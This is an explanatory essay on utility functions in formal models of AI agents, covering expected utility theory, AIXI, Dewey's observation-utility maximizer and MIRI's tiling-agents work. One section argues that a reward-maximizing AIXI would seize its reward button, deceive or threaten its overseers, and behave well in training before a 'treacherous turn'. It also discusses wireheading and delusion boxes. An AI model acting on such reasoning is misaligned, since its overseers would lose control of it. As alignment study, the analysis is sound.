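# Utility Functions in Formal Models of AI Agents: Modeling Convenience or Substantive Commitment?

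## What is a utility function in a model of an agent, and what would it mean to be committed to one?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers more. Economists and philosophers use these functions to describe choice under uncertainty, and AI theorists borrowed them to describe machines. In much early AI safety theory, researchers imagine an idealized agent, give it a goal in the form of a utility function or reward signal, and prove something about what it would do.

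Readers disagree about what such a proof commits its author to. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the source of much of this work, say they used simple cases to clear up confusion. On this account, the utility function is a modeling convenience that makes a problem precise enough to work on and implies nothing about whether real AI has one. Critics read the same papers as evidence that MIRI expected future AI to literally maximize a utility function, or meant to build an AI that did. That would make the utility function a substantive commitment, meaning a claim about what advanced AI will be like or how people should build it.

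### The people and the works

MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it and set much of its research direction. Nate Soares joined as a researcher in 2014 and became executive director a year later. The mathematician Benja Fallenstein was a research fellow there and wrote several of the formal papers with Soares. Another mathematician, Stuart Armstrong, worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and collaborated with MIRI. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, developed his theory independently of MIRI, whose researchers used and criticized it.

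Their main works on the subject, in order:

- 2000: Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, introduces the agent now known as AIXI, which has unlimited computation and maximizes expected reward in an unknown computable environment. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a gentler exposition.
- 2010: Armstrong proposes utility indifference, a way of adjusting a utility function so that the agent gains nothing by making a chosen event more or less likely.
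- 2012: Fallenstein, in *Why you must maximize expected utility*, defends expected utility as the form that any consistent set of aims must take.
- 2013: Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff publish their work on tiling agents, whose rule for acting approves building successors that use the same rule and share the same goal.
- 2014: Soares and Fallenstein set out MIRI's technical research agenda.
- 2015: Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong publish a joint paper on corrigibility, an agent's disposition to tolerate or assist correction and shutdown by its makers.
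- 2017: Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, explains why anyone would bring expected utility into a discussion of advanced AI at all.

### Outcomes and expected utility

In this literature, the definition of an agent can be minimal. Hutter defines it as a system that interacts with an environment in cycles, producing an action and receiving a perception in each one. "Outcome" is harder to define, and many textbooks barely define it. Fallenstein defines it as a complete description of the world, past, present and future, reduced to the information that matters to the agent's final values. If an agent doesn't care how the sun's atoms are arranged, two worlds that differ only in that arrangement are the same outcome.

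Usually the agent does not know which outcome an act will bring. To compare acts anyway, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given the act, and adds up:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

An expected utility maximizer picks the act with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. Taking it guarantees being dry but encumbered, which has utility 5. Leaving it gives a 60 percent chance of getting wet (utility 0) and a 40 percent chance of being dry and unencumbered (utility 10). The expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the maximizer takes the umbrella.

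If the utilities are instead 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the ranking of the three outcomes stays the same. But the gamble now has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with a certain 4 for taking the umbrella, so the agent leaves it at home. The choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order, and someone has to explain what those gaps measure.

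### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered this in the 1940s by starting from preferences between gambles and deriving the numbers from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives their four axioms, which in words are:

1. Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
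3. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so after one mixes both, at the same odds, with any third gamble.

An agent's preferences over gambles satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

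The proof constructs utilities from the agent's preferences. With finitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity let us rank them from worst to best, and we assign 0 to the worst and 1 to the best. By continuity, each outcome in between has a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for sure and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is p. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is therefore 3/4. Independence lets us replace every prize in a more complicated gamble with its equivalent best-or-worst gamble, which reduces the whole to a single chance of the best outcome. That chance equals the original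 gamble's expected utility, and the agent wants it to be as high as possible.

Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so utilities of 1, 4 and 5 for the three cities would represent the same preferences as 0, 3/4 and 1.

The axioms rule out some patterns of choice that people actually show. Maurice Allais found the best-known case in the 1950s. In a lottery with 100 tickets, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But many of the same people prefer a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 and the rest pay nothing to one in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and the rest pay nothing. If the utility of receiving nothing is zero, the first preference requires 0.34 × U($2,400) to exceed 0.33 × U($2,500), and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function over sums of money fits both.

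One can still give such a chooser a utility function by counting more than money as part of the outcome, for example the chagrin of having passed up a sure thing. Fallenstein does something similar for a parent who would rather toss a coin than decide which child gets the family car, treating "I tossed a coin and the younger one got it" as a different outcome from "I picked the younger one". But the more an observer may include in the outcomes, the less anyone can infer about what the agent will do from the fact that it has a utility function.

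The theorem yields a description of choices. Its proof uses only the agent's preferences, so it would hold equally well for a machine that looked up each choice in an enormous table and never computed a utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection about people, raised by Lyle Zynda and others, that being representable by a probability function and a utility function is different from having them. A person who can be described as maximizing expected utility, with beliefs that obey the laws of probability, can also be described as having beliefs that violate those laws and not maximizing expected utility. Concluding that an agent really is as described requires a further premise that the mathematics doesn't provide.

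### Explicit and as-if utility functions

The distinction is easy to draw for machines, at least at the extremes. A simple chess program that scores the positions it can reach and plays the move with the best score has an explicit utility function, which a programmer can find in the code, read and replace. A thermostat has no such function. It switches the heating on when the room falls half a degree below the set point and off when the room is half a degree above. An observer may still find it useful to describe the thermostat as preferring rooms near the set temperature. If that description predicts its switching, the observer has given it an as-if utility function, and nothing in the device need correspond to it.

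Some systems fall between the two because their behaviour fits the formula but their parts don't. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* gives the example of a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements. The theorems specify how an ideal reasoner must act, but they don't require separate modules for forming beliefs and ranking options, and the filter has no such division.

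Much of the case for expecting utility maximizers rests on coherence arguments, according to which an agent that does not act as if maximizing expected utility will accept sure losses. The conclusion, as Bales states it in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, is that artificial general intelligences will behave "as if" maximizing expected utility. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, suspects that the dangers people associate with expected utility maximizers really come from a narrower class of agents, those that are goal-directed or explicitly maximize a reward.

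### Reward and utility

Reward is a number that the agent receives as input. Hutter splits each perception into an ordinary observation and a reward, and defines the agent's utility as the sum of its future rewards. He says the reward comes from outside because humans will eventually be the agent's environment, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong.

A utility function does not have to come from a reward signal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) lets utility be any function from the whole history of actions and observations to a number between 0 and 1, and treats AIXI as the special case in which the function comes from a reward. Hutter, who introduced AIXI, also separates utility from reward in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025). AIXI as first defined covers only agents that maximize an external reward signal,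 and the paper extends it to a much wider class of utility functions.

An agent that maximizes reward has reason to do different things from an agent whose utility function ranks states of the world. Suppose a person rewards a robot for a clean room by pressing a button. If the robot maximizes reward, it values the button presses, and it values the clean room only as a way to get them. If its utility function ranks states of the room, the button is useful to it only as information.

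Rewards and general utility functions also differ technically in how they handle endings. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with two actions. The safe action always pays a reward of 1, while the risky one has a one-half chance of ending the interaction and otherwise pays 2. If the first step's reward is weighted by 1/2 and each later weight is half the one before, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. With rewards, the modeler doesn't have to specify how bad stopping is, because the sum adds nothing after the end. A modeler who replaces the reward with a general utility function, and interprets a history that breaks off as death, has to decide what that history is worth.

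Some researchers think the distinction makes little practical difference. The reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a received signal. According to Wyeth and Hutter, the theorems about when a sum of rewards can represent a set of preferences typically rely on Markov assumptions, roughly that the present state contains everything needed to predict the next. Wyeth and Hutter drop those assumptions in their own setting.

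### Five things an author may mean

Suppose a paper contains the words "let the agent maximize U". The author could mean at least five things by them.

1. It may be notation. Hutter remarks that most, if not all, known facets of intelligence can be formulated as maximizing some utility function. Taken by itself, that is a remark about what the formula can express, and a chess player, a sequence predictor and a foraging animal all fit it.

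2. The author may want a simple case that exposes a difficulty. If an agent with a definite goal and unlimited computation still gets into trouble, more computing power won't remove the trouble. Wyeth and Hutter use AIXI this way when they say that its drive to maximize reward would arguably lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give. The point is worth having even though nobody can build AIXI, which is uncomputable. MIRI's later word for research meant to let people think about a topic without talking nonsense is "deconfusion".

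3. U may describe a limit that capable agents approach. Fallenstein compares the perfect Bayesian reasoner to a Carnot engine, the theoretically perfect heat engine, which no one can build but which still teaches engineers something about real ones. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report with Hutter among its authors, call AIXI the "formal asymptotic limit of machine intelligence" while granting that a significant gap separates it from today's practice.

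4. It may be a design to aim for. Wyeth and Hutter come close to this when they write that, for AI alignment, "we may desire a modular and user-specifiable utility function".

5. Or the author may be making a forecast: advanced AI will contain such a function and consult it when it chooses.

Notation and the simple case are modeling conveniences. A design goal and a forecast are substantive commitments, since later events or better engineering could show them to be mistaken. The limit falls between these groups and is disputed, because it can be a claim about a standard or about machines. Genewein and colleagues base their use of the word "limit" on the theorem that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with the simpler ones weighted more heavily. The theorem bounds performance, but an agent that comes near the bound need not resemble AIXI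 inside, just as an efficient engine need not look like Carnot's.

*What are we assuming about utility functions?* distinguishes two hypotheses about future AI. One is that the first artificial general intelligence will behave as if it maximized some utility function. The other is that AI will do so more and more as it moves well beyond human level. Someone could believe the second and doubt the first, and so expect some years of capable machines that only loosely fit that description. Both hypotheses concern behaviour, so neither predicts that AI will have an explicit utility function.

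An author can hold any of these views without holding the next. Wyeth and Hutter see advantages in a utility function that users can specify, but in the same passage they note that frontier AI is pretrained mainly by next-token prediction, which involves no such function. Someone else might expect AI systems to have explicit utility functions and also think this is the worst possible design.

A text's wording doesn't always show which view its author holds. Fallenstein uses "must" in the essay's title and tells readers that they might as well program their "genie", an idealized AI, with a utility function. The genie is a metaphor, but Fallenstein explains this only in a note near the end, so the advice first looks like a design proposal. Fallenstein adds in the same note that nobody actually trying to program a friendly AI should discard expected utility theory lightly. The essay therefore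 defends the theory as an ideal and leans somewhat towards giving a real AI a utility function.

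## What does AIXI assume about goals, and what was it used to show?

AIXI is a good first case for these readings because Hutter defines it completely, in one line. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simplest version. The agent lives for m cycles. In cycle k it has a history of actions, observations and rewards behind it, and it chooses

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

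where a, o and r stand for action, observation and reward. The last sum runs over every program q that, given the actions a₁ … aₘ, prints the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ.

### The action rule

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each program q is a hypothesis about the environment. It takes the agent's actions as input and outputs what the agent would see and how much reward it would get. A program counts only if it reproduces the whole history so far, so AIXI learns by discarding programs that have predicted wrongly. Random environments need no separate treatment because each one is a mixture of deterministic environments.

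A program q of length ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so every extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed this weighting in the 1960s for predicting sequences. It combines Occam's razor, which favours simple hypotheses, with Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence.

The square bracket holds the sum of rewards from now to the end of the agent's life. To its left, maximization alternates with averaging. AIXI assumes it will pick the best action on each of its own turns, and on the environment's turns it averages over what might happen, using the programs' weights. Chess programs search in a similar pattern, except that they assume the opponent will make the most damaging move.

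Suppose that only two programs have survived, one 3 bits long and one 5 bits long. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 once we rescale them to add up to 1. (The formula skips the rescaling, which doesn't affect which action comes out on top.) Action A pays 1 if the shorter program is right and 0 if the longer one is. Action B pays 0 and 5. With one cycle left:

- A is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.
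- B is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.0.

AIXI takes B, even though B will probably pay nothing.

The alternation starts to matter when two cycles are left, with the same payoffs in each. The reward from taking B reveals which program is right, because one predicted 0 and the other 5. AIXI can then choose the better action for that program, so the expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 for the second cycle and 2.8 for both cycles together. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance could do no better than B twice, for an expected total of 2.0.

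### The goal arrives as an input

In this example, the payoffs fully specify AIXI's goal. If B's payoff under the longer program were 3 instead of 5, B's value would be only 0.6, and AIXI would choose A with the same beliefs and the same decision rule. AIXI receives the payoffs, along with its observations, from whatever environment it interacts with, and its formula does not determine them.

Hutter counts this as a strength. In the 2003 exposition, he writes that except in special cases we know neither the utility function nor the environment in advance, and that AIXI is supposed to solve both problems. The programs predict rewards as well as observations, so AIXI learns which actions lead to reward as it learns how the world works. To play chess, it needs only a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times, and nobody has to define winning for it. For a humanoid robot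 with an AIXI "brain", Hutter suggests a reward that combines the robot's own well-being, such as its battery level, with reward and punishment from teachers. But that is advice about what to connect to the reward input, and an agent connected to a thermometer instead would still be AIXI.

AIXI therefore has an explicit utility function, but in a rather thin sense. Its rule contains the bracketed sum, which is the same whether the owner wants it to win at chess or clean floors.

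The modeler does have to set one part of the goal, namely how far ahead the agent counts rewards. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marcus Hutter* episode, Hutter explains why this is awkward. If the agent lives forever and counts every reward equally, earning 0.1 per cycle and earning 1 per cycle both add up to infinity. Such an agent can also be lazy for ten years and catch up afterwards. Giving later rewards less weight solves both problems, but the usual way of doing this creates an effective horizon, and for every fixed horizon there is some problem that requires a longer one. Hutter proposes a discount under which the agent plans ahead for about as long as it has already lived.

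### Why AIXI would seize the reward channel

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey written at MIRI, imagine that AIXI's programmers press a button whenever it does something they like. One can spell out the argument that AIXI would take over the button as follows:

1. AIXI chooses the action that begins the plan with the highest expected sum of received rewards.
2. Those rewards reach it through something physical, here a person, a button and a wire.
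3. Some of AIXI's hypotheses describe this arrangement correctly, and experience favours them because they predict the rewards well.
4. The same hypotheses predict what would happen if AIXI got hold of the button, or if it threatened or deceived the person who presses it.
5. If a plan within AIXI's power would give it lasting control of the button, that plan brings the highest possible reward in every later cycle. Pleasing the programmers can't bring more, and will usually bring less.
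6. AIXI therefore goes for the button once the expected gain outweighs the cost and the risk of failing.

Suppose that 100 cycles remain and that obeying yields a reward of 1 in half of them, for a total of 50. Seizing the button takes 10 cycles without reward and succeeds with probability 0.7. Success yields a reward of 1 in each of the other 90 cycles, and failure yields nothing. The expected reward from seizing the button is 0.7 × 90 = 63, so AIXI tries it. With only 15 cycles left, the expected reward is 7.5 for obeying and 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 for seizing the button, so AIXI obeys. It may also obey because it expects a better opportunity later. Demski and Garrabrant warn that such a system could act as intended throughout training while planning to take control after deployment, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn".

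Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave a formal version in 2011, which *Model-based Utility Functions* summarizes. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets the agent alter its own inputs. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the box exists, using it brings a constant reward of 1, while not using it brings a lower average reward, r. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists. Using the box is then worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most r × P + (1 − P), if we generously assume a perfect reward of 1 when there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box whenever P is greater than 1/(2 − r). An agent that averages 0.5 without the box will use it once it is more than two-thirds sure the box exists, and one that averages 0.9 will do so at about 91 percent. For any r below 1, the agent will use the box once P is close enough to 1.

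Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes two quantities that the button story treats as one. ("Wireheading" means taking control of one's own reward. The term comes from rats that neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains.) In chess, for example, a judge looks at the board and determines an inner reward of 1 if the agent has won and −1 if it has lost. The agent receives an observed reward, which is the inner reward after any distortion the agent has introduced. If the agent has rigged its sensor to report 1, the observed reward is 1 even when it has lost. AIXI's formula adds up the observed rewards and does not include the inner reward.

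*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis with browser demonstrations, presents the choice in a small grid of tiles. One tile lets the agent change its sensors so that every later reward is the largest whole number JavaScript handles safely, about 10^16, which is far more than it can earn without tampering. Because the designers put the tile there, the demonstration illustrates what a reward maximizer should prefer, but it isn't evidence that such an agent would find a way to tamper with its reward if nobody had provided one.

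In 2012 Hutter listed questions about how an AIXI robot might behave in society. He answered "likely no" to whether it would hack its reward system, because he thought that the agent, like an addict, would die and so receive little long-term reward. But this assumes that hacking shortens the agent's life, and an agent that expected this would look for a plan that secured both its reward and its survival. His list also included whether the robot would manipulate or threaten its teacher, and he did not answer "likely no" to that. His 2025 warning with Wyeth about power-seeking is much less hopeful.

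The argument depends mainly on its first step, that AIXI predicts future rewards and chooses its actions to obtain them. A system trained with rewards need not do this. In model-free reinforcement learning, a neural network maps situations to actions, and a training algorithm uses the rewards to make some actions more likely and others less likely. The network doesn't have to represent reward at all, let alone aim for it. If it never grabs the button during training, no reward reinforces grabbing the button. AIXI doesn't need to have been rewarded for an action in order to choose it. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, points out that agents of this type calculate their policy from scratch at each step by working out the value of the alternatives. AIXI can therefore prefer a plan that nobody has tried. Training might also produce a network that plans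 for reward, but one would have to show that separately.

The argument also assumes that the agent can take control of the channel that delivers its reward. If the environment contained only a chessboard and AIXI could only make legal moves, it would have no way to do this.

### Scoring outcomes with a utility function instead

Whether the agent seizes the button also depends on what it adds up. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed an alternative, the observation-utility maximizer, which predicts each plan's outcome and scores it with the agent's current utility function. If that function values clean floors, a plan to seize the button and leave the floor dirty gets a low score. Dewey's change removes the problem Demski and Garrabrant describe, in which a reward maximizer works against each attempt to keep it from taking over its reward.

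A related problem takes its place, because someone has to write the utility function or arrange for the agent to learn it. If the agent learns it from people, and a drug exists that makes people want only the drug, the agent could make its task much easier by giving it to them. Demski and Garrabrant suspect that, in general, whatever one marks as the true repository of value gets hacked. Still, the conclusion that AIXI would seize its reward channel applies to planners that maximize a received signal, not to every agent with a utility function.

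The "knowledge-seeking agents" that Aslanides and colleagues describe support the same point. They keep AIXI's beliefs and planning and differ only in their utility functions. One version values reductions in its own uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, as in the example above, that uncertainty is about 0.72 bits. Actions A and B would each remove all of it, so the knowledge seeker is indifferent between them, while AIXI prefers B. Ring and Orseau argue that agents of this kind will not consistently choose the delusion box, presumably because an agent learns very little from seeing what it has arranged to see.

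All these utility functions score histories, which suits AIXI because its programs print inputs. But most goals people would want to give a machine are about the world. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) calls scoring histories perhaps the paper's most questionable assumption. It is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends rather than the people themselves.

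A utility function over states of the world is much harder to define for AIXI, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs and only their output has a fixed meaning. One program might represent a floor as an array of numbers, another might spread it across the terms of an equation, and a third might print the right camera images without containing anything identifiable as a floor. To count clean floors, the utility function would have to find the floors in all of these, including programs that no human has ever looked at. More evidence may not help, because two programs that print the same observations forever fit every history equally well, even if the floor is clean in one and filthy in the other. MIRI's example of a machine told to make as much diamond as possible illustrates the same difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant include a version of it, which they call "ontological crises", in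 their list of open problems. They ask what an agent should do when it finds that its goal describes the world in terms that don't match the real one. *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes that the agent first learn a model of its environment and that utility then be a function of that model. This gives the utility function something to apply to, but someone must still specify which parts of the model matter.

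### When expected utility has no value

Even if we accept a utility function over histories, its expected value may not exist. De Blanc proved that it does not exist for any agent that meets two conditions. First, the agent gives every computable environment some probability, with a computable lower limit on how small that probability can be. Second, its utility function is unbounded, and a program can take any number and find a sequence of perceptions with at least that much utility.

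The trouble is that utilities can grow faster than probabilities shrink. A program's weight falls by half with each extra bit, but it takes only a few symbols to write 10^(10^10). In more detail:

1. List all the programs that compute a number.
2. For each of them there is an environment that matches everything the agent has perceived so far and then delivers perceptions worth at least that number.
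3. Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs produces. No computable function can stay above B(j) from some point on.
4. The probabilities of the environments can fall only as fast as some computable function allows, so again and again a utility comes along that is large enough to cancel out the improbability.
5. Infinitely many environments therefore contribute at least 1 each to the expected utility, and the total is infinite or undefined.

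This holds for every policy, whatever the agent has seen, so comparing policies by expected utility gives no answer. The problem doesn't arise with bounded rewards, because if no reward exceeds 1 and the agent runs for m cycles, no plan can be worth more than m.

Wyeth and Hutter appear to be the first to have worked out rigorously which general utility functions AIXI can take. A bounded utility function does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Suppose an agent can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the cycle in which it presses. Pressing in cycle 10 gives 0.9, pressing in cycle 100 gives 0.99, and never pressing gives nothing. Pressing a cycle later is always better, so no policy is optimal. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that a long enough initial part of a history determines the utility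 of the whole to any desired precision. They prove that AIXI then has an optimal policy. Since a continuous function on these histories is also bounded, de Blanc's result does not apply to their agents.

Wyeth and Hutter also have to deal with programs that stop printing. No algorithm can filter these out in advance, so AIXI has to include them, and the modeler has to decide what it means when a program stops. It could mean that the agent has died, or that the program, as a hypothesis, makes no further predictions and the agent doesn't know what comes next. They know of no strong argument for the first reading, and they explore the second by having the agent assume the worst outcome that the program leaves open.

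Whether silence is read as death or as ignorance can change what the agent does. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent takes the safe action if silence is death. If silence is ignorance, the worst that can follow it is the environment's lowest reward, 1 per cycle. The risky policy is then worth 4/3 and the safe one 1, so the agent takes the risky action. The two readings agree when 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, because the worst continuation is then zero reward forever, the same as death.

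Continuous utility functions are still functions of histories, though, and the problem of finding floors inside programs is where it was.

### What Hutter claims for AIXI

In the paper that introduced AIXI, Hutter said there were strong arguments that it is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". His *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls it the first complete theory of AI, says it turns the field's conceptual problems into computational ones, and compares it to quantum electrodynamics as a complete theory of chemical processes. In 2012 he called it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, using the quotation marks himself, and added that it is more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. AIXI is only limit-computable, meaning that a procedure can produce guesses that eventually settle on its action, but without indicating when they have settled.

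The proved results are more modest than "most intelligent" suggests. AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. No agent has a higher average reward either, but that average uses AIXI's own weights, which depend on the programming language used to measure program length. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on agents that learn alongside other agents, describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for the single-agent case, then explains how bad weights can make it perform poorly. Some weights make AIXI follow a given policy forever, even when a far better one is available, as long as the given policy does tolerably well. Such weights can work by making AIXI confident that any departure from the policy leads to disaster, so that it never departs and never learns otherwise. Aslanides and colleagues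 add that AIXI generally explores too little to become optimal in the long run.

Hutter did want people to build things from AIXI. He defined a computable version, AIXItl, that considers only programs up to length l and running time t. Its computation time grows as t × 2^l, and for programs of 100 bits, 2^l is already about 10^30. A rougher approximation replaces ideal prediction with a practical data-compression method and ideal planning with a search method from computer Go. It learned Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter calls AIXI a "gold standard" and also "completely useless from a practical point of view", and recommends borrowing from it when making design choices. He therefore treats it both as a limit to measure agents against and as a design to approximate. In the 2017 survey, he and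 his coauthors are more reserved, presenting AIXI and its relatives as models of rational behaviour and not as practical algorithms.

### AIXI as a foil

Researchers at MIRI were more interested in what AIXI leaves out. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, wrote *The Problem with AIXI* as a dialogue between "Rob", who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and "Xia", an imaginary defender of AIXI. Rob's complaint is that AIXI stands outside its world, not that it is uncomputable. Only actions and perceptions pass between AIXI and the world. Any AIXI-like machine that somebody built would be a physical object, and an anvil could crush it. AIXI could learn to predict what its camera shows as the anvil falls, but it assumes that it will go on choosing actions afterwards as before.

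Xia suggests training AIXI to fear anvils by lowering its reward a little whenever it starts to lift one. Rob answers that AIXI would learn what its programmers consider dangerous, which may differ from what is dangerous. AIXI would also learn little from small punishments about a permanent one, so it might jump off a cliff to check whether there is a large reward at the bottom. It would notice, too, that punishment comes only when somebody's hand is near the button, and would try the cliff again when nobody was around.

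Xia's better suggestion is to let the programs halt, as a stand-in for death. Rob replies that a program that reproduces AIXI's past and then halts is longer than one that reproduces it and carries on, so AIXI, which has never died, will always favour the second. This is a little overstated, because the version of AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter use already includes programs that stop producing output, and so gives some probability to an ending. But nothing in that version connects the ending with damage to one particular computer in the room, which was Rob's main point.

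AIXI's utility function does not cause this problem. As Rob says, an agent with a reasonable understanding of its place in the world would have reason to avoid its own destruction under almost any goal. AIXI would not understand what the anvil does to it no matter how wise a utility function replaced its rewards.

*Embedded Agency* illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and is clever enough to hold every possible game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clear boundary between herself and her surroundings, is too small to hold a full model of the world, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything else. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei.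 Demski and Garrabrant say they set AIXI up as "a bit of a foil", but that it can also serve as inspiration, because they feel they really understand how Alexei works and want to understand Emmy equally well.

"Embedded Agency" discusses problems with Emmy's goals, including the reward button, but most of the difficulties it describes would remain even if her goals were beyond dispute. The clearest case is an agent that must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. The agent knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it found a proof of the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", it would take the $5. That would make the sentence true, because the agent would get $5 and would not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that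 if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove this about a sentence, one can prove the sentence itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, even though there is nothing wrong with its utility function, which is the number of dollars it receives.

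## Where does the goal enter the work on tiling agents, and how much depends on it?

Löb's theorem, which caused a problem for the agent choosing between $5 and $10, also causes one when an agent considers building another. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked this out in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They treat self-modification as a special case of building another agent, because an AI that rewrites its own code is building a successor that takes over its hardware. Since most rewrites should leave most of the agent unchanged, they look for agents that approve of successors very like themselves, goals included, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky's announcement of the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), lists it among open problems in "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for AI that reliably does good.

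### A goal that is either met or missed

The agent at the core of the draft has no utility function. It has a goal G, which is a statement about how things turn out, and G is either true or false. It also has a set of axioms T, which includes arithmetic and a description of its world. Its rule is:

do b only if T proves "if I do b, then G".

If the agent finds no such proof for any action, it does nothing.

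Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use the example of two registers whose contents should sum to 8 and multiply to 12. 2 and 6 meet both conditions, so the agent can prove that writing them achieves the goal G, and may write them. It should find no proof for 3 and 5, whose product is 15. The pair 4 and 4 also fails, and is no better or worse than 3 and 5 because G doesn't rank failures.

### What a parent has to prove

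Now suppose that the agent can't write to the registers itself but can build a child that will. Parent and child use the same axioms and the same rule, and the parent doesn't know which numbers the child will choose. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The parent has to reason as follows:

1. It may build the child only if T proves that building the child leads to G.
2. It reads the child's code and proves that the child does an action a only if □(a → G).
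3. Suppose the child does a. Then □(a → G), by step 2.
4. To get to G, the parent needs a → G itself. So far it has only the fact that a proof of a → G exists.
5. T must therefore prove □(a → G) → (a → G) for every action a that the child might choose.

(The parent must also prove that the child will find something to do, but with numbers this small it could settle that by brute search.)

Trust comes in at Step 5. As LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page explains, trust between agents that share their axioms would mean a formal proof that everything later agents conclude is true.

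If the parent could work out that the child will write 2 and 6, it could check that one action and skip step 5. But such a parent would already have solved the problem and would gain nothing from the child's thinking. The programmers of a strong chess engine expect it to win even though they can't predict its moves, and a self-improving AI would be in the same position with a smarter successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that a parent be able to approve a child whose actions it can't predict. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

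### Why Löb's theorem blocks the last step

The case of the $5 and $10 bills used Löb's theorem (1955) to get from a proof of □φ → φ to a proof of φ. The theorem applies to any system T that includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, so T can prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true" only for statements that T can prove anyway.

The derivation uses three facts about provability. If T proves φ, it also proves □φ. T proves that if an implication and its first part are both provable, so is its second part. And T proves □φ → □□φ. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ.

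1. By the method Gödel used to build self-referring sentences, there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ.
2. Inside T, suppose □L. Since L is equivalent to □L → φ, we also have □(□L → φ).
3. From □L we get □□L. Combining this with □(□L → φ) gives □φ.
4. By assumption □φ implies φ. So T proves □L → φ.
5. But that sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also proves □L.
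6. From □L and □L → φ, T proves φ.

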